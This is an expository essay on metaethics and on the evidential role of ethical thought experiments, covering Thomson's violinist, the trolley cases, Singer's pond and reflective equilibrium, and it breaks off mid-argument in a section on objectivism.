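# Metaethical positions and what thought experiments can settle in ethics

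## What metaethics asks and how a thought experiment in ethics works

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them can be true, and what would make them true. "Breaking promises is wrong" is a first-order claim. It belongs to ethics itself, and someone who accepts it has a reason to keep promises. "The wrongness of breaking promises does not depend on what anyone thinks about it" is a metaethical claim. It concerns only what sort of thing wrongness is, not whether to keep promises.

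People can agree at one of these levels and disagree at the other. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, finds an early metaethical debate in Plato's *Republic*. Thrasymachus says that the powerful invented justice for their own advantage. Glaucon also thinks people created it, but as a convention that leaves everyone better off. Socrates treats it as an eternal standard by which we can judge conventions, not as an invention. A reader who agrees with Socrates about the nature of justice still has to decide what it demands, for example whether we should make people happy or treat them with respect.

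### Three questions and five positions

The main metaethical positions differ in how they answer three questions. Are moral claims attempts to state facts? If so, are any of them true? And if some are true, does their truth depend on what someone thinks or feels?

| Position | Do moral claims aim to state facts? | Are any true? | Does their truth depend on what someone thinks or feels? |
|---|---|---|---|
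| Non-cognitivism | No, they express attitudes, plans or prescriptions | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Error theory | Yes | No | Does not arise |
| Subjectivism | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the attitudes of an individual, actual or idealised |
| Cultural relativism | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the standards of a culture |
| Objectivism | Yes | Yes | No |

Richard Joyce illustrates most of these in *Moral Anti-Realism*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. For non-cognitivism, he uses A. J. Ayer's proposal that "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. A tone of voice is not truth-apt, meaning it cannot be true or false. He compares the error theorist to an atheist who hears someone say that God loves them. The atheist thinks the speaker means to state a fact, but that nothing in the world makes the statement true. For the question about dependence,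 Joyce uses a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anyone believes but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that. Objectivists think wrongness is stance-independent, like the diamond's composition, meaning that it holds whatever any person or group thinks or feels about it. Subjectivists and cultural relativists think it is more like the diamond's price.

Many authors call objectivism "moral realism", but the label can mislead. In *Realism, Moral*, Sayre-McCord (2013) defines realism by two theses: that people making moral judgements purport to report moral facts, and that some of those reports are true. A subjectivist can accept both. Subjectivists and objectivists disagree only about whether moral facts depend on anyone's attitudes.

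Objectivists accept that the wrongness of cruelty depends on minds in one sense, because cruelty hurts and pain is a state of mind. They deny that anyone's opinion of cruelty, or feeling about it, is what makes it wrong. Objectivists can also accept that duties vary between groups. Joyce imagines someone who believes that different castes have different duties and that the universe simply is that way. This person is an objectivist, because they don't believe that any group's outlook makes those duties what they are. Cultural relativism, as a metaethical position, also requires that a culture's own standards make moral claims true or false.

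### The parts of a thought experiment

Many arguments in first-order ethics rely on imagined cases. In *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, Georg Brun (2017) divides the procedure into three steps. First, someone describes a scenario and asks a question about it. The person running the experiment then thinks the scenario through and reaches a verdict. Finally, the verdict serves as a premise, usually alongside unstated premises, in an argument for a conclusion about some target, such as a moral principle. Brun calls the scenario, question and verdict the "core" thought experiment, and the core plus the argument the "extended" thought experiment.

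The division is useful because people who disagree about a famous case are often disagreeing about different parts of it. In Brun's example, the driver of a runaway trolley can steer away from five workers and towards one. Suppose the verdict is that the driver may steer, and the target is the thesis that the number of lives at stake matters morally. The verdict establishes the thesis only with the extra assumption that the difference in numbers is why steering is permissible, and someone can accept the verdict while doubting that assumption.

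Brun deliberately leaves open what happens when someone "thinks the scenario through". The verdict is often an intuition, a judgement that the person has not consciously inferred from anything, but it can also be a deduction. For example, a philosopher who believes in an exceptionless ban on killing might deduce that the driver must not steer. The scenario can be something that really happens, such as a child falling into a pond. Every scenario leaves out details, which suggests that they make no difference, but sometimes they do. Scenarios in which only torture will reveal a hidden bomb in time assume that the torturer knows this, but real interrogators do not.

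Physicists typically use thought experiments to work out what would happen. In ethics, the author stipulates what happens and asks how we should judge it, so no later observation can check the answer. In *Thought Experiments and Conceptual Analysis in Ethics*, Cekiera (2023) reports a common claim that ethical thought experiments are about things in the world, while those in other parts of philosophy are about concepts. The five metaethical positions disagree about which things in the world, if any, ethical thought experiments are about. An objectivist can treat a verdict as evidence of a moral fact, while a subjectivist will treat it as evidence about somebody's attitudes.

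Philosophers use cases in at least four ways: to refute a claim, to support one, to illustrate one, or to explore which features of a situation matter. Brun adds others, including persuasion and the special role that some imagined situations play inside a theory. Refuting is easier than supporting, because a single counterexample disproves a claim about all cases, while a single favourable case does little to establish it. Cohnitz and Häggqvist add in *Thought Experiments in Current Metaphilosophical Debates* that philosophers are free to invent their scenarios, so inventing one that fits a theory counts for very little in the theory's favour. The exception is support for the modest claim that something is possible. If torture is permissible in the bomb scenario, the same argument supports the claim that torture can be permissible and refutes the claim that it never is.

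### The violinist

The best-known refuting case in ethics comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971). Her opponents argue that a fetus is a person, every person has a right to life, and this right outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens in and to her body, so abortion is impermissible. Most writers argued about whether the fetus is a person. Thomson thinks it is not one at conception, but she assumes it is for the sake of argument and asks whether the conclusion follows.

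You wake up in bed, back to back with an unconscious stranger. He is a famous violinist with a fatal kidney ailment. The Society of Music Lovers searched all the medical records and found that you alone have the right blood type to help him. So its members kidnapped you, and last night they plugged his circulatory system into yours so that your kidneys can clean his blood as well as your own. The director of the hospital is sorry and would never have allowed this, but unplugging you now would kill the violinist. He needs only nine months to recover, and then he can live without you. Do you have to stay plugged in?

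Thomson agrees that it would be very kind of you to stay plugged in to the violinist, but asks whether you would have to if it were for nine years or the rest of your life. The director says that violinists are persons, that all persons have a right to life, and that this right outweighs your right to decide what happens to your body, so you can never unplug yourself. Thomson expects you to find that outrageous. If it is, something is wrong with the argument against abortion, because the director is using the same argument.

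Thomson's diagnosis is that people read too much into the right to life. They suppose that it includes a right to whatever one needs in order to stay alive, even another person's body. The case against that supposition runs as follows:

1. The violinist, like every person, has a right to life.
2. He will die unless he goes on using your kidneys.
3. If a right to life included a right to be kept alive by another person's body, then the violinist would have a right to go on using your kidneys, and you would do him an injustice by unplugging yourself.
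4. You would do him no injustice by unplugging yourself.
5. Therefore a right to life does not include a right to be kept alive by another person's body.

The argument is valid. Premises 1 and 2 come from the story and from the opponents' own view of rights, and premise 3 spells out what the supposition would mean in this case. Premise 4 needs the most support because it goes further than the verdict most readers first draw from the story, which is that you don't have to stay. Someone could accept that verdict and still think that the violinist has a right to your kidneys, though one that gives way when honoring it would keep you in bed for nine years. Thomson therefore needs a separate reason for saying that he has no such right. She argues that nobody has a right to use your kidneys unless you have given them that right. She supports this with another case, in which only the touch of Henry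 Fonda's cool hand on her brow could save her life. It would be very nice of him to fly in from the West Coast, but she would have no right to have him do so.

Thomson then varies the story to distinguish what you ought to do for someone from what they have a right to demand of you, two ideas that premise 4 could easily blur. If the violinist needs you for only one hour, at no risk to your health, she thinks you ought to stay. Leaving would be indecent but not unjust, in her view, because he has no more right to your kidneys for an hour than for nine years. She acknowledges that some people use the word "right" more broadly, so that someone has a right to whatever you ought to do for them. But she says even they must admit that you need not stay for years.

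An opponent can avoid the conclusion in line 5 by insisting that the violinist does have a right to your kidneys, but that this right is outweighed. However, the original argument against abortion depends on the right to life outweighing a person's right over their own body, and the opponent has now described a case in which it does not. Brun gives this as the standard reading of the violinist case, as a counterexample to the claim that one person's right to life always outweighs another's right to decide about their body. The story therefore supports two refutations that need different verdicts, and this one needs only the weaker verdict that you may leave.

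The five lines don't mention abortion, so to reach a conclusion about it Thomson has to argue that pregnancy resembles the story in the ways that matter. Critics usually attack this step. The music lovers kidnapped you, which makes your position look like pregnancy after rape and not much like pregnancy after voluntary sex. Thomson replies with another invented case, in which people-seeds drift through the air like pollen and take root in carpets. You fit the finest mesh screens to your windows, but a seed gets in through a flaw in one of them. She thinks the person-plant has no right to your house, even though you opened the window knowing that screens sometimes fail. James Robert Brown and Yiftach Fehige, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), observe that an opponent can answer with a new version of the scenario that supports the opposite conclusion.

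Thomson's conclusion is limited. She does not hold that abortion is always permissible, and thinks it would be indecent to have one in the seventh month just to avoid postponing a trip abroad. She also does not claim a right to the death of the fetus. If the violinist somehow survives being unplugged, you may not then cut his throat. *Counterintuitive intuitions*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, states the result about right: if abortion is wrong, it must be wrong for some reason other than that it violates a right to life. This defeats only one of the arguments against abortion.

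### The trolley pair and the pond

Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) introduced the runaway tram case and paired it with another. The tram's driver can steer onto a track with one man on it instead of a track with five. In the other case, a judge can save five hostages from a mob by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both choices exchange one life for five, yet most of us accept the first and reject the second. Foot argues that the driver must injure somebody and should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge would injure one man to help others, and our duty not to injure is stricter than our duty to help.

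In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) challenged Foot's explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander. In the case now widely known as Switch, a trolley is heading for five workmen, and you can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. If you do nothing, you injure nobody and merely fail to save five, so Foot's explanation seems to forbid you to act. Thomson thought that you may throw the switch. In Footbridge, you stand on a bridge above the track beside a very large man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him in front of it. Everybody Thomson asked said that you may not. Acting kills one and saves five in both cases, so the problem is to explain why it seems permissible in Switch but not in Footbridge.

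Thomson uses this pair of cases to explore, changing one detail at a time to see whether the verdict changes. She considers, for instance, whether the verdicts differ because some killings use the victim as a means. In Switch you do not need the one workman, since the five would be just as safe if he were not there. So she changes the case to make the side track loop back to the main one, where the trolley would hit the five if the man's body did not stop it. Now you do need him. Thomson cannot believe that a bit of extra track makes a major moral difference, and concludes that the explanation in terms of use is too simple. She proposes instead that you may divert an existing threat from more people to fewer, but not by means that themselves violate an important right of the person who will die. On this view you may turn the trolley but not push a man off a bridge, because only the push itself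 violates such a right.

Thomson and many other philosophers treated her verdict on Switch as a fixed point for decades, but another imagined case led her to change her mind. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, she gave the bystander a third option, to turn the trolley onto himself. Morality does not require him to die for the five, but if he is unwilling to do so, he may not make somebody else die for them. That seems just as true when he doesn't have the third option.

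The drowning child, by contrast, was introduced to illustrate a principle. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) first states that if we can prevent something very bad from happening without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. He then applies this principle to a case in which he walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy. The article became famous for the conclusion he draws next, that neither distance nor the number of other people who could help reduces our duty to people dying of hunger abroad.

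Readers have mostly treated the pond case as evidence, either for Singer's principle or, by analogy, directly for giving, rather than as an illustration. Singer encourages this reading when he teaches. Before the class discusses global poverty, he asks his students what a passer-by should do, and they predictably say that the child matters more than a pair of shoes. In 1972, though, he denied that ordinary moral judgements have any bearing on whether his conclusion is valid. Someone who holds that view can hardly use ordinary judgements about ponds as evidence. Anyone assessing the case has to ask whether it is being used as evidence or as an illustration, since an illustration can make a principle perfectly clear without giving any reason to believe it.

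### Four things "settle" could mean

Whether thought experiments can settle anything in ethics depends a good deal on the word "settle".

In the most ambitious sense, a thought experiment settles a moral question by proving a moral truth. If the violinist case did this, a person who thought it through would come to know that you may unplug yourself, and perhaps some general truth about rights as well. The verdict would have to be true, and the person would need good grounds for trusting it. To learn a general truth, they would also need grounds for generalizing from this case to others. Brun doubts that a single case can prove so much. He uses reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting verdicts, principles and background theories to one another until they fit, and on that method no verdict is justified on its own.

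One true verdict about a case is enough to refute a general principle that covers it. Nobody has to explain why you may unplug yourself, or say what the correct theory of rights is. But the principle does have to cover the case, so a philosopher who offers a rule only as a guide to life in the actual world can dismiss a counterexample about people-seeds.

A thought experiment can also expose an inconsistency, even if the verdict is false, as long as somebody accepts it. A person who believes that the right to life includes the use of another's body, and also that unplugging yourself does the violinist no injustice, has to give up one of these beliefs once they have heard the story. The story does not settle which one, and a person sufficiently attached to the principle may decide that you must stay connected for nine years. Some inconsistencies are only apparent. Someone who would save the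 drowning child but gives nothing to famine relief contradicts themselves only if they also accept a principle that covers both situations.

Finally, a sincere verdict can reveal what someone values. Thomson interpreted one disagreement about trolleys this way. In her variant of Switch, a mayor has set out picnic tables on a disused side track and promised the patients of a nearby hospital that no trolley will ever run there. One patient is having lunch on the track when the trolley comes, and the mayor is standing by the switch. Thomson thought he clearly may not turn the trolley onto the side track. To her great surprise, some of the people she asked thought he could, and she concluded that they took the patient's right to be less stringent than she did. Their answers showed how much weight each side gave to a promise when five lives were at stake, but not which side was correct or whether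 there is a correct weight.

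## Whether a view about the nature of morality should change how cases are used

Thomson and the people who disagreed with her about the picnic tables could argue for years without asking whether a promise has a correct weight. Most philosophers who work with cases likewise compare verdicts, adjust principles, and leave it to metaethicists to say what the verdicts are evidence of. This division of labor is sensible if the neutrality thesis is true. McPherson (2008), in *Metaethics and the Autonomy of Morality*, defines it as the thesis that no metaethical theory is relevant to the justification of first-order theories.

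### Two kinds of neutrality

J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, distinguished rejecting morality, or the current morality of one's society, from holding a view about the status of moral values. In a 1977 passage that Bloomfield's *Archimedeanism and Why Metaethics Matters* quotes, he called these kinds of view "not merely distinct but completely independent". Someone can deny that there are any moral facts and still take a stand against cruelty.

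Bloomfield proposes a test for this independence. A metaethical claim is neutral about a first-order claim if you can consistently accept or reject either one whatever you think of the other. "The world contains no mind-independent moral properties" passes the test when paired with "Abortion is immoral", because all four combinations of accepting and rejecting them are consistent.

Other metaethical claims fail it. McPherson's example is a view that G. E. Moore attributed to Jeremy Bentham, that the word "right" means "conducive to general happiness". This is a claim about the meaning of a word, but anyone who accepts it has also accepted a utilitarian account of right action. Schroeder (2015), in *Normative Ethics and Metaethics*, went through the main positions one by one and got mixed results:

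- **Non-cognitivism** is usually neutral. If people use "wrong" to condemn things, nothing follows about what is wrong.
- **Relativism** is neutral only while it is vague. Suppose a relativist says that "Stealing is wrong" is true, when members of a culture say it, exactly when their culture's standards forbid stealing. Members who accept this theory can infer that stealing is wrong exactly when their own standards forbid it, which is a first-order claim.
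- **Error theory** can go either way. If nothing is morally required, then on the usual understanding everything is permitted, including pushing the man off the bridge. An error theorist can avoid this result by holding that "permitted" and "required" share a false presupposition, so that neither word applies to anything.

A metaethical position may have implications for method even if it is neutral about moral conclusions. For example, it can leave open whether you may unplug yourself from the violinist and still imply a good deal about whether your reaction to the story is a reason to think you may. Brun holds that nobody can analyze the use of cases as evidence without making some metaethical assumptions.

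John Rawls, the political philosopher who made reflective equilibrium famous, also hoped to keep metaethics out of the method. In 1974 he suggested that moral theorists "bracket the problem of moral truth" and study the moral conceptions that people hold, or would hold under suitable conditions (Kauppinen and Hirvelä 2022, *Reflective Equilibrium*).

### Dworkin's challenge

In 1996, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against separating metaethics from first-order ethics, on the grounds that there is no standpoint outside ethics from which to be neutral about it. Orsi's *Meta-ethical Disagreements* (2020) reconstructs his argument as a dilemma in which a supposedly metaethical dispute is either merely verbal or really a first-order ethical dispute.

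Orsi illustrates this with pairs of utilitarians who agree that an act is right if and only if it maximizes pleasure. In one pair, A thinks being right is the same property as maximizing pleasure, and B thinks it is a further, non-natural property that all and only pleasure-maximizing acts have. Dworkin thinks they differ only in jargon. In another pair, B thinks rightness depends on how people in certain conditions react, and A denies this. Dworkin accepts that this disagreement is real but thinks it is a moral one, because B has to say that genocide would not have been wrong if those people had not reacted against it.

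Dworkin also argues that skeptics about moral truth take sides without noticing. If there is no right answer to whether slavery is wicked, then it is false that slavery is wicked, and so slavery is not wicked. Bloomfield replies that the same reasoning works in reverse. If there is no right answer, then it is false that slavery is not wicked, and so slavery is wicked. Since the same premise leads to both conclusions, the argument does not show that the skeptic sides with the slaveholder.

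McPherson answers the dilemma with an example of two utilitarian theists who believe that God approves of all and only the right acts. One thinks God's approval makes those acts right, and the other denies this. They agree about which acts are right in every possible situation but disagree about what makes them right. Orsi objects that what makes acts right is itself a moral question. That seems fair, since first-order theories also try to answer it. But McPherson also mentions a utilitarian who thinks that "morally right act" and "act that maximizes happiness" are synonyms, and it is hard to see how a dispute about whether they are synonyms could be a moral one.

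Orsi himself replies to Dworkin that many metaethical disputes are about how we should conduct moral arguments. He cites an argument by David Enoch, an objectivist. When two people's preferences conflict, tossing a coin is a fair way to decide. If moral claims merely state or express attitudes, a coin toss should also be a fair way to settle moral disagreements, but people seem entitled to stand their ground in moral disagreements. Enoch's argument relies on a claim about what people should do when they disagree, but it doesn't imply anything about which acts are right. On Orsi's account, then, Dworkin's challenge fails because metaethics has consequences for how we should argue about morality. Anyone who argues from the violinist case therefore has a reason to care about these consequences.

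### McPherson's argument for doing both together

In a later paper, McPherson (2012), in *Unifying Moral Methodology*, defends what he calls the unity thesis, that the best way to construct a first-order theory is to do metaethics alongside it. The argument has four premises:

1. There are live questions about how to justify first-order theories.
2. Metaethical research can help to resolve those questions.
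3. The best way to construct a first-order theory draws on any research that could help to resolve them, as long as that research is not much worse supported than first-order research is.
4. Metaethical research is not much worse supported than first-order research.
5. Therefore the best way to construct a first-order theory draws on metaethical research.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Philosophers disagree about whether far-fetched cases are admissible, whether to trust intuitions about cases more than those about principles, and whether psychological experiments matter.

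McPherson supports premise 2 by comparing three metaethicists. Russ Shafer-Landau thinks that moral facts are not natural facts and that we can know some fundamental moral principles a priori, without relying on observation. A philosopher who agrees can reasonably hope to learn something about rights by thinking carefully about the violinist case.

Richard Boyd thinks that moral words refer to whichever clusters of natural properties causally regulate our use of those words. The word "water" works similarly, and nobody discovered that water is H2O by consulting their intuitions. If Boyd is right, we should investigate morality roughly as the human sciences investigate their subjects. McPherson points out that this would count against Frances Kamm's method, which relies almost entirely on her own reactions to intricate invented cases. It would be like trying to understand economic growth through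 intuitions about outlandish economies.

Allan Gibbard, an expressivist, thinks his view pushes us to treat our existing moral judgments as legitimate by default, but also to discredit any set of attitudes that makes life go badly for the people who have them and those they care about. On his view, your verdict on the violinist would start with some authority but could lose it if living by such verdicts did enough harm.

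Shafer-Landau and Boyd are both objectivists, so objectivism alone does not determine how someone should use cases. Neither does the view that moral properties are natural. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit share that view with Boyd, but they think commonplaces and clear examples of wrongdoing help to fix what "wrong" means, which gives intuitions a much larger role. McPherson traces this difference to their theories of meaning.

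To support premise 3, McPherson imagines an inquirer with two conflicting bodies of evidence about a moral principle. The inquirer also has fairly good evidence for a metaethical theory that implies only one of the two bodies is reliable. She would be a worse inquirer if she ignored the theory. If the theory were only a vague hunch, she could reasonably ignore it, just as physicists don't stop work whenever quantum mechanics conflicts with somebody's metaphysical intuitions. The argument therefore needs premise 4.

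The obvious objection to premise 4 is that metaethics is full of controversy, whereas nobody doubts that it is wrong to torture an innocent child for fun. McPherson replies that this compares metaethical theories with a particular moral judgment. General theories are controversial in both metaethics and ethics, and both fields contain claims that hardly anyone disputes. One such claim in metaethics is that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way.

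McPherson adds two reasons to think metaethics may even be better supported than first-order ethics. Metaethicists have to make their theories fit with what we know about language and the rest of the world, while people often do first-order ethics in isolation. Emotion and self-interest are also more likely to distort first-order judgments. Someone who enjoys eating meat has a motive to think it is permissible, but little motive to favor one theory of what "permissible" means.

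I find premise 4 plausible as a comparison between theories. That is all McPherson needs, because the unity thesis covers only general theories such as utilitarianism, not narrower ones such as theories of consent or just war. But Thomson's article on abortion does not offer a general theory. She uses a verdict about one case against one argument, and a reader may be surer of that verdict than anybody can be of Boyd's theory of meaning. Such a reader could reasonably find a theory less credible because it gives the verdict almost no weight. McPherson leaves room for this response. The unity thesis does not include the claim that metaethics comes first, and McPherson is sympathetic to the idea that first-order ethics should also inform metaethics.

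### Reflective equilibrium and the violinist

Nelson Goodman's account of how we justify rules of logic partly inspired Rawls's method. Goodman thought that we amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it violates a rule we are unwilling to amend. Rawls applied a similar idea to ethics.

A person using the method of reflective equilibrium starts with their considered judgments, which can be about particular cases or general matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, these are judgments someone makes when they are reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The person then looks for principles that would explain these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other, and they continue until all the principles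 and judgments fit together.

People who only tidy up their initial judgments reach a *narrow* reflective equilibrium. To reach a *wide* one, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories about other subjects. For example, Derek Parfit argued that the boundaries between persons are less deep than we suppose. If he is right, it is easier to accept that a benefit to one person can make up for a harm to another, as utilitarians believe. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish considering everything relevant, so a wide equilibrium is an ideal to approach.

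To see how this works, suppose that someone who has just read Thomson's story believes all of the following:

- **Principle:** When one person's right to life conflicts with another person's right to decide what happens to their body, the right to life always wins.
- **Conflict:** These two rights conflict in the violinist's case.
- **Verdict:** You may unplug yourself.

The first two beliefs together imply that you may not unplug yourself, so the three cannot all be true. But any two of them are consistent, so the person can remove the inconsistency by giving up any one.

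| Belief given up | What the person now thinks | What they still have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The right to life sometimes loses, for example when it would take nine months of someone else's body | When it loses, and whether pregnancy is such a case |
| Conflict | The right to life does not include the use of another person's kidneys, so unplugging yourself does not violate it | What the right to life does include, and why it still forbids cutting the violinist's throat |
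| Verdict | You have to stay connected for nine months | Whether you would have to stay for nine years, or for life |

Every counterexample has this structure. Logic only rules out keeping all the beliefs, so the person needs something else to choose between the revisions. They might be much surer of one belief than of the others, or they might find that another case favors one of the revisions, as Thomson's story about Henry Fonda favors giving up the claim that the rights conflict.

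A reader might also decide that the verdict on Thomson's violinist case was never a considered judgment. Thomson puts the reader in the hospital bed, and Rawls distrusts judgments by people who stand to lose from the answer. The reader can test this by retelling the story with a stranger connected to the violinist. If the verdict changes, they have a reason to set the original one aside that doesn't depend on any principle about rights.

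More reflection may not lead everyone to the same conclusions. Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe Oona, who believes that hard work deserves a reward, but also that determinism is true and therefore nobody is morally responsible for anything. She keeps a modified version of her belief about desert because she is surer of her ethics than of her metaphysics. Somebody with the same beliefs but more confidence in determinism could reasonably give up the belief about desert and adopt a roughly utilitarian view of economic justice.

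### Whether the method is neutral

People who hold any of the five metaethical positions could follow these steps. They would disagree about what they had achieved by the end.

An objectivist hopes that the beliefs in equilibrium are true. Coherence alone does not show this, since false beliefs can support one another just as well as true ones. Objectivists therefore need an independent reason to think their considered judgments are at least somewhat reliable. Kauppinen and Hirvelä think the most plausible version of reflective equilibrium assumes this initial credibility and uses coherence to amplify it. If two people reach conflicting equilibria, an objectivist has to say that at least one of them is mistaken. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks an objectivist can accept this by treating the method as a way to justify beliefs, without expecting those beliefs always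 to be true.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä discuss a subjectivist view on which coherent sets of beliefs *make* moral claims true, so that torture is wrong because the belief that it is wrong belongs to such a set. On this view, someone who reaches a full equilibrium has reached the truth. The drawback is that torture might be wrong for me but not for you.

For a cultural relativist, one person's equilibrium is not enough, because the relevant standards belong to a group. A relativist would be more interested in the public versions of the method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, for instance, discussed their theory of disadvantage with disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, then revised it in response. The later Rawls looked for political principles that people with different moral outlooks could each accept for their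 own reasons. Such agreement could help show what a society's standards are, though neither project assumes that those standards make anything right.

A non-cognitivist could value equilibrium because it makes a person's attitudes or plans consistent. An error theorist would say that Oona has only replaced one set of untrue beliefs with another that is more consistent.

So the steps are compatible with all five positions, but what someone can conclude from completing them depends on which position is correct. Metaethics also enters the process itself, because wide equilibrium requires people to consider every reasonable argument for or against a principle, and some of those arguments have metaethical premises. McPherson concludes that only Rawls's early, narrow version keeps metaethics out. Rawls could set aside the question of moral truth while he was describing what people think, but someone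 who wants to know whether to *believe* the principles they end up with has to address it.

Some critics say this openness makes the method empty. Singer calls it "close to vacuous", and Joseph Raz complains that it just returns us to ordinary philosophical argument. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, largely agrees but points out that its users may not decide in advance that some class of judgments is already justified, or that some class of considered judgments should be left out. Philosophers who want to derive ethics from self-evident axioms, or to ignore all verdicts about cases, therefore have to reject the method.

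### Coherent prejudice

The most serious objection to reflective equilibrium is that prejudices can fit together too. Richard Brandt argued that holding a moral belief firmly gives it no more credibility than a piece of fiction, and asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another. Singer suggested in 1974 that our intuitive moral judgments probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that helped groups to survive in conditions that no longer exist. Kauppinen and Hirvelä call the general argument "Garbage In, Garbage Out":

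1. The outcome of the method depends on the moral intuitions that people start with.
2. Many influences that have nothing to do with moral truth shape those intuitions.
3. If a belief depends on influences that have nothing to do with its truth, it is not justified.
4. Therefore the beliefs that people reach by the method are not justified.

Critics usually support the second premise with evolutionary explanations of our moral feelings and with experiments in which the wording or order of cases affected people's verdicts.

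Knight replies that wide equilibrium gives people ways to find their prejudices. It requires them to ask where their beliefs came from, compare them with the views of people inside and outside their own society, and look for experiences that might correct a one-sided upbringing. Knight's example of such an experience is a white middle-class man watching a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. Someone who realizes that they hold a view about sex only because of a religion they no longer believe in will probably drop it.

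This helps only people who notice the problem. Kauppinen and Hirvelä mention a person who judges one job candidate better than another because of prejudice but sincerely believes that they are not prejudiced. The person's beliefs all fit together, so nothing prompts them to reconsider.

Another reply is that the critics rely on moral beliefs themselves. To show that an influence has nothing to do with moral truth, you need some idea of what the moral truth is. Enoch points out that evolution probably disposed us to think survival is good, and that survival probably *is* good, in which case evolution pushed us in roughly the right direction. I think this works against the claim that all our intuitions are unreliable. But it doesn't defend verdicts that depend on the wording of a case, since nobody thinks the wording makes a moral difference.

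Singer's alternative was to set aside particular judgments and start again from axioms that are as close to self-evident as possible. Kauppinen and Hirvelä think this is riskier, because an abstract principle can seem true and still have abhorrent consequences, which someone who ignores cases has no way to notice. It also doesn't avoid the original worry, since our sense that an axiom is self-evident has causes too, and they might be no more reliable than the causes of our judgments about particular cases.

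Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give the extreme example of a person whose considered judgments include that we are morally required to kill people at random from time to time. Yuri Cath responds that a single strange judgment would not survive reflection, because it would conflict with too many of the person's other judgments. To keep it, the person would need a whole system of similarly bad beliefs. But someone could have such a system, and reflection might then leave them with coherent beliefs that still include a requirement to kill at random.

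How damaging this is depends on metaethics. An objectivist can say that the killer is mistaken and that the method failed to reveal the mistake. A subjectivist who thinks that a person's own coherent beliefs determine what is right for them has to accept that this person is required to kill at random, or else explain why these beliefs don't count.

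## Objectivism: verdicts as evidence of independent moral facts

Objectivists can call the person who believes in killing at random mistaken because they hold that some moral claims are true and that their truth is stance-independent. It can't depend on anyone's attitudes, including those they would hold after reflection. Sharon Street, who rejects objectivism, points out in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that her own side can also deny that thinking something right makes it right. Suppose your reasons are whatever you would judge them to be in reflective equilibrium. You could be wrong about them today, but the truth about them would still depend on your attitudes as a whole. Objectivists, by contrast, think Hitler was depraved and would have been even if the whole world had admired him after any amount of reflection.

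People also call an inquiry "objective" when bias and self-interest don't affect it. Kantymir (2016) notes in *Varieties of Objectivity* that some philosophers, such as Christine Korsgaard and T. M. Scanlon, build their accounts of moral truth on this idea. On these accounts, a moral claim is true if the right procedure would produce it. Objectivism, as used here, is a view about the moral facts, so someone can accept it and still reason very badly about them.

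### Absolutism, universalism and certainty

Objectivists need not be absolutists, who believe that some moral rules have no exceptions. An objectivist can agree with Thomson that it matters a great deal whether the violinist needs your kidneys for an hour or for nine years, because the length of time is a fact about the situation, not an opinion about it. And a cultural relativist can be an absolutist, if their culture's standards forbid lying in all circumstances.

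Universalists believe that the same moral requirements apply to everybody. Joyce's believer in castes, who thinks the universe assigns different duties to different people, is an objectivist but not a universalist. Someone could also be a universalist without being an objectivist, for example by holding that acts are right because a perfectly informed and impartial observer would approve of them. That standard applies to everyone but depends on the observer's attitude.

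Objectivists don't have to be certain of anything in ethics. If the moral facts don't depend on us, we can easily get them wrong. Enoch makes this point in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, in reply to the worry that his view encourages fanatics. He says that we all have to decide what to believe about whether smoking causes cancer, but our decisions don't change whether it does, and the same goes for morality. He also doubts that we can make sense of tolerance without objectivism, since people who condemn intolerance usually think it is wrong even where everyone approves of it.

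### Natural and non-natural facts

Objectivists disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. Naturalists think they are identical with, or made up of, ordinary facts, which can cause things and which the sciences can study. On Boyd's view, for example, goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs and tend to support one another, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life. Non-naturalists, including Moore, Shafer-Landau and Enoch, think moral facts are a separate kind of fact that can't be captured in other terms. On most versions of this view, moral facts don't cause anything.

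Some naturalists are not objectivists. Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is whatever she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. Facts about what someone would want are natural facts. But as Street points out, on this view a long life would no longer be good for Ann if she changed so much that, even fully informed, she would not want to care about living longer. An objectivist about Ann's good must say that a long life could still be good for her.

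### The argument from how morality appears

Enoch thinks that most people are already objectivists, including many who call themselves relativists, and he offers three tests to show it. One uses a joke about a child who hates spinach and is glad of it, because if he liked spinach he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the only thing wrong with spinach is that the child dislikes it. Enoch compares the child with someone who is glad not to have grown up in the eighteenth century, because they would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. He doesn't find this funny. He thinks it makes as much sense as being glad you weren't born in the Middle Ages and brought up to believe that the sun goes round the earth.

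Another test is what disagreement feels like. Enoch says that arguing about abortion feels like arguing about whether humans are warming the planet, not about whether dark chocolate is better than milk chocolate. The remaining test is a thought experiment about a society in which everyone approves of discrimination against women. Enoch thinks the discrimination would obviously still be wrong there, whereas top hats would no longer be unfashionable if we all wore them and thought they were cool.

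These observations support the following argument:

1. When we argue, deliberate and imagine other societies, we treat moral truths as independent of what anyone thinks or feels.
2. We should accept that things are as they appear unless we have a strong reason not to.
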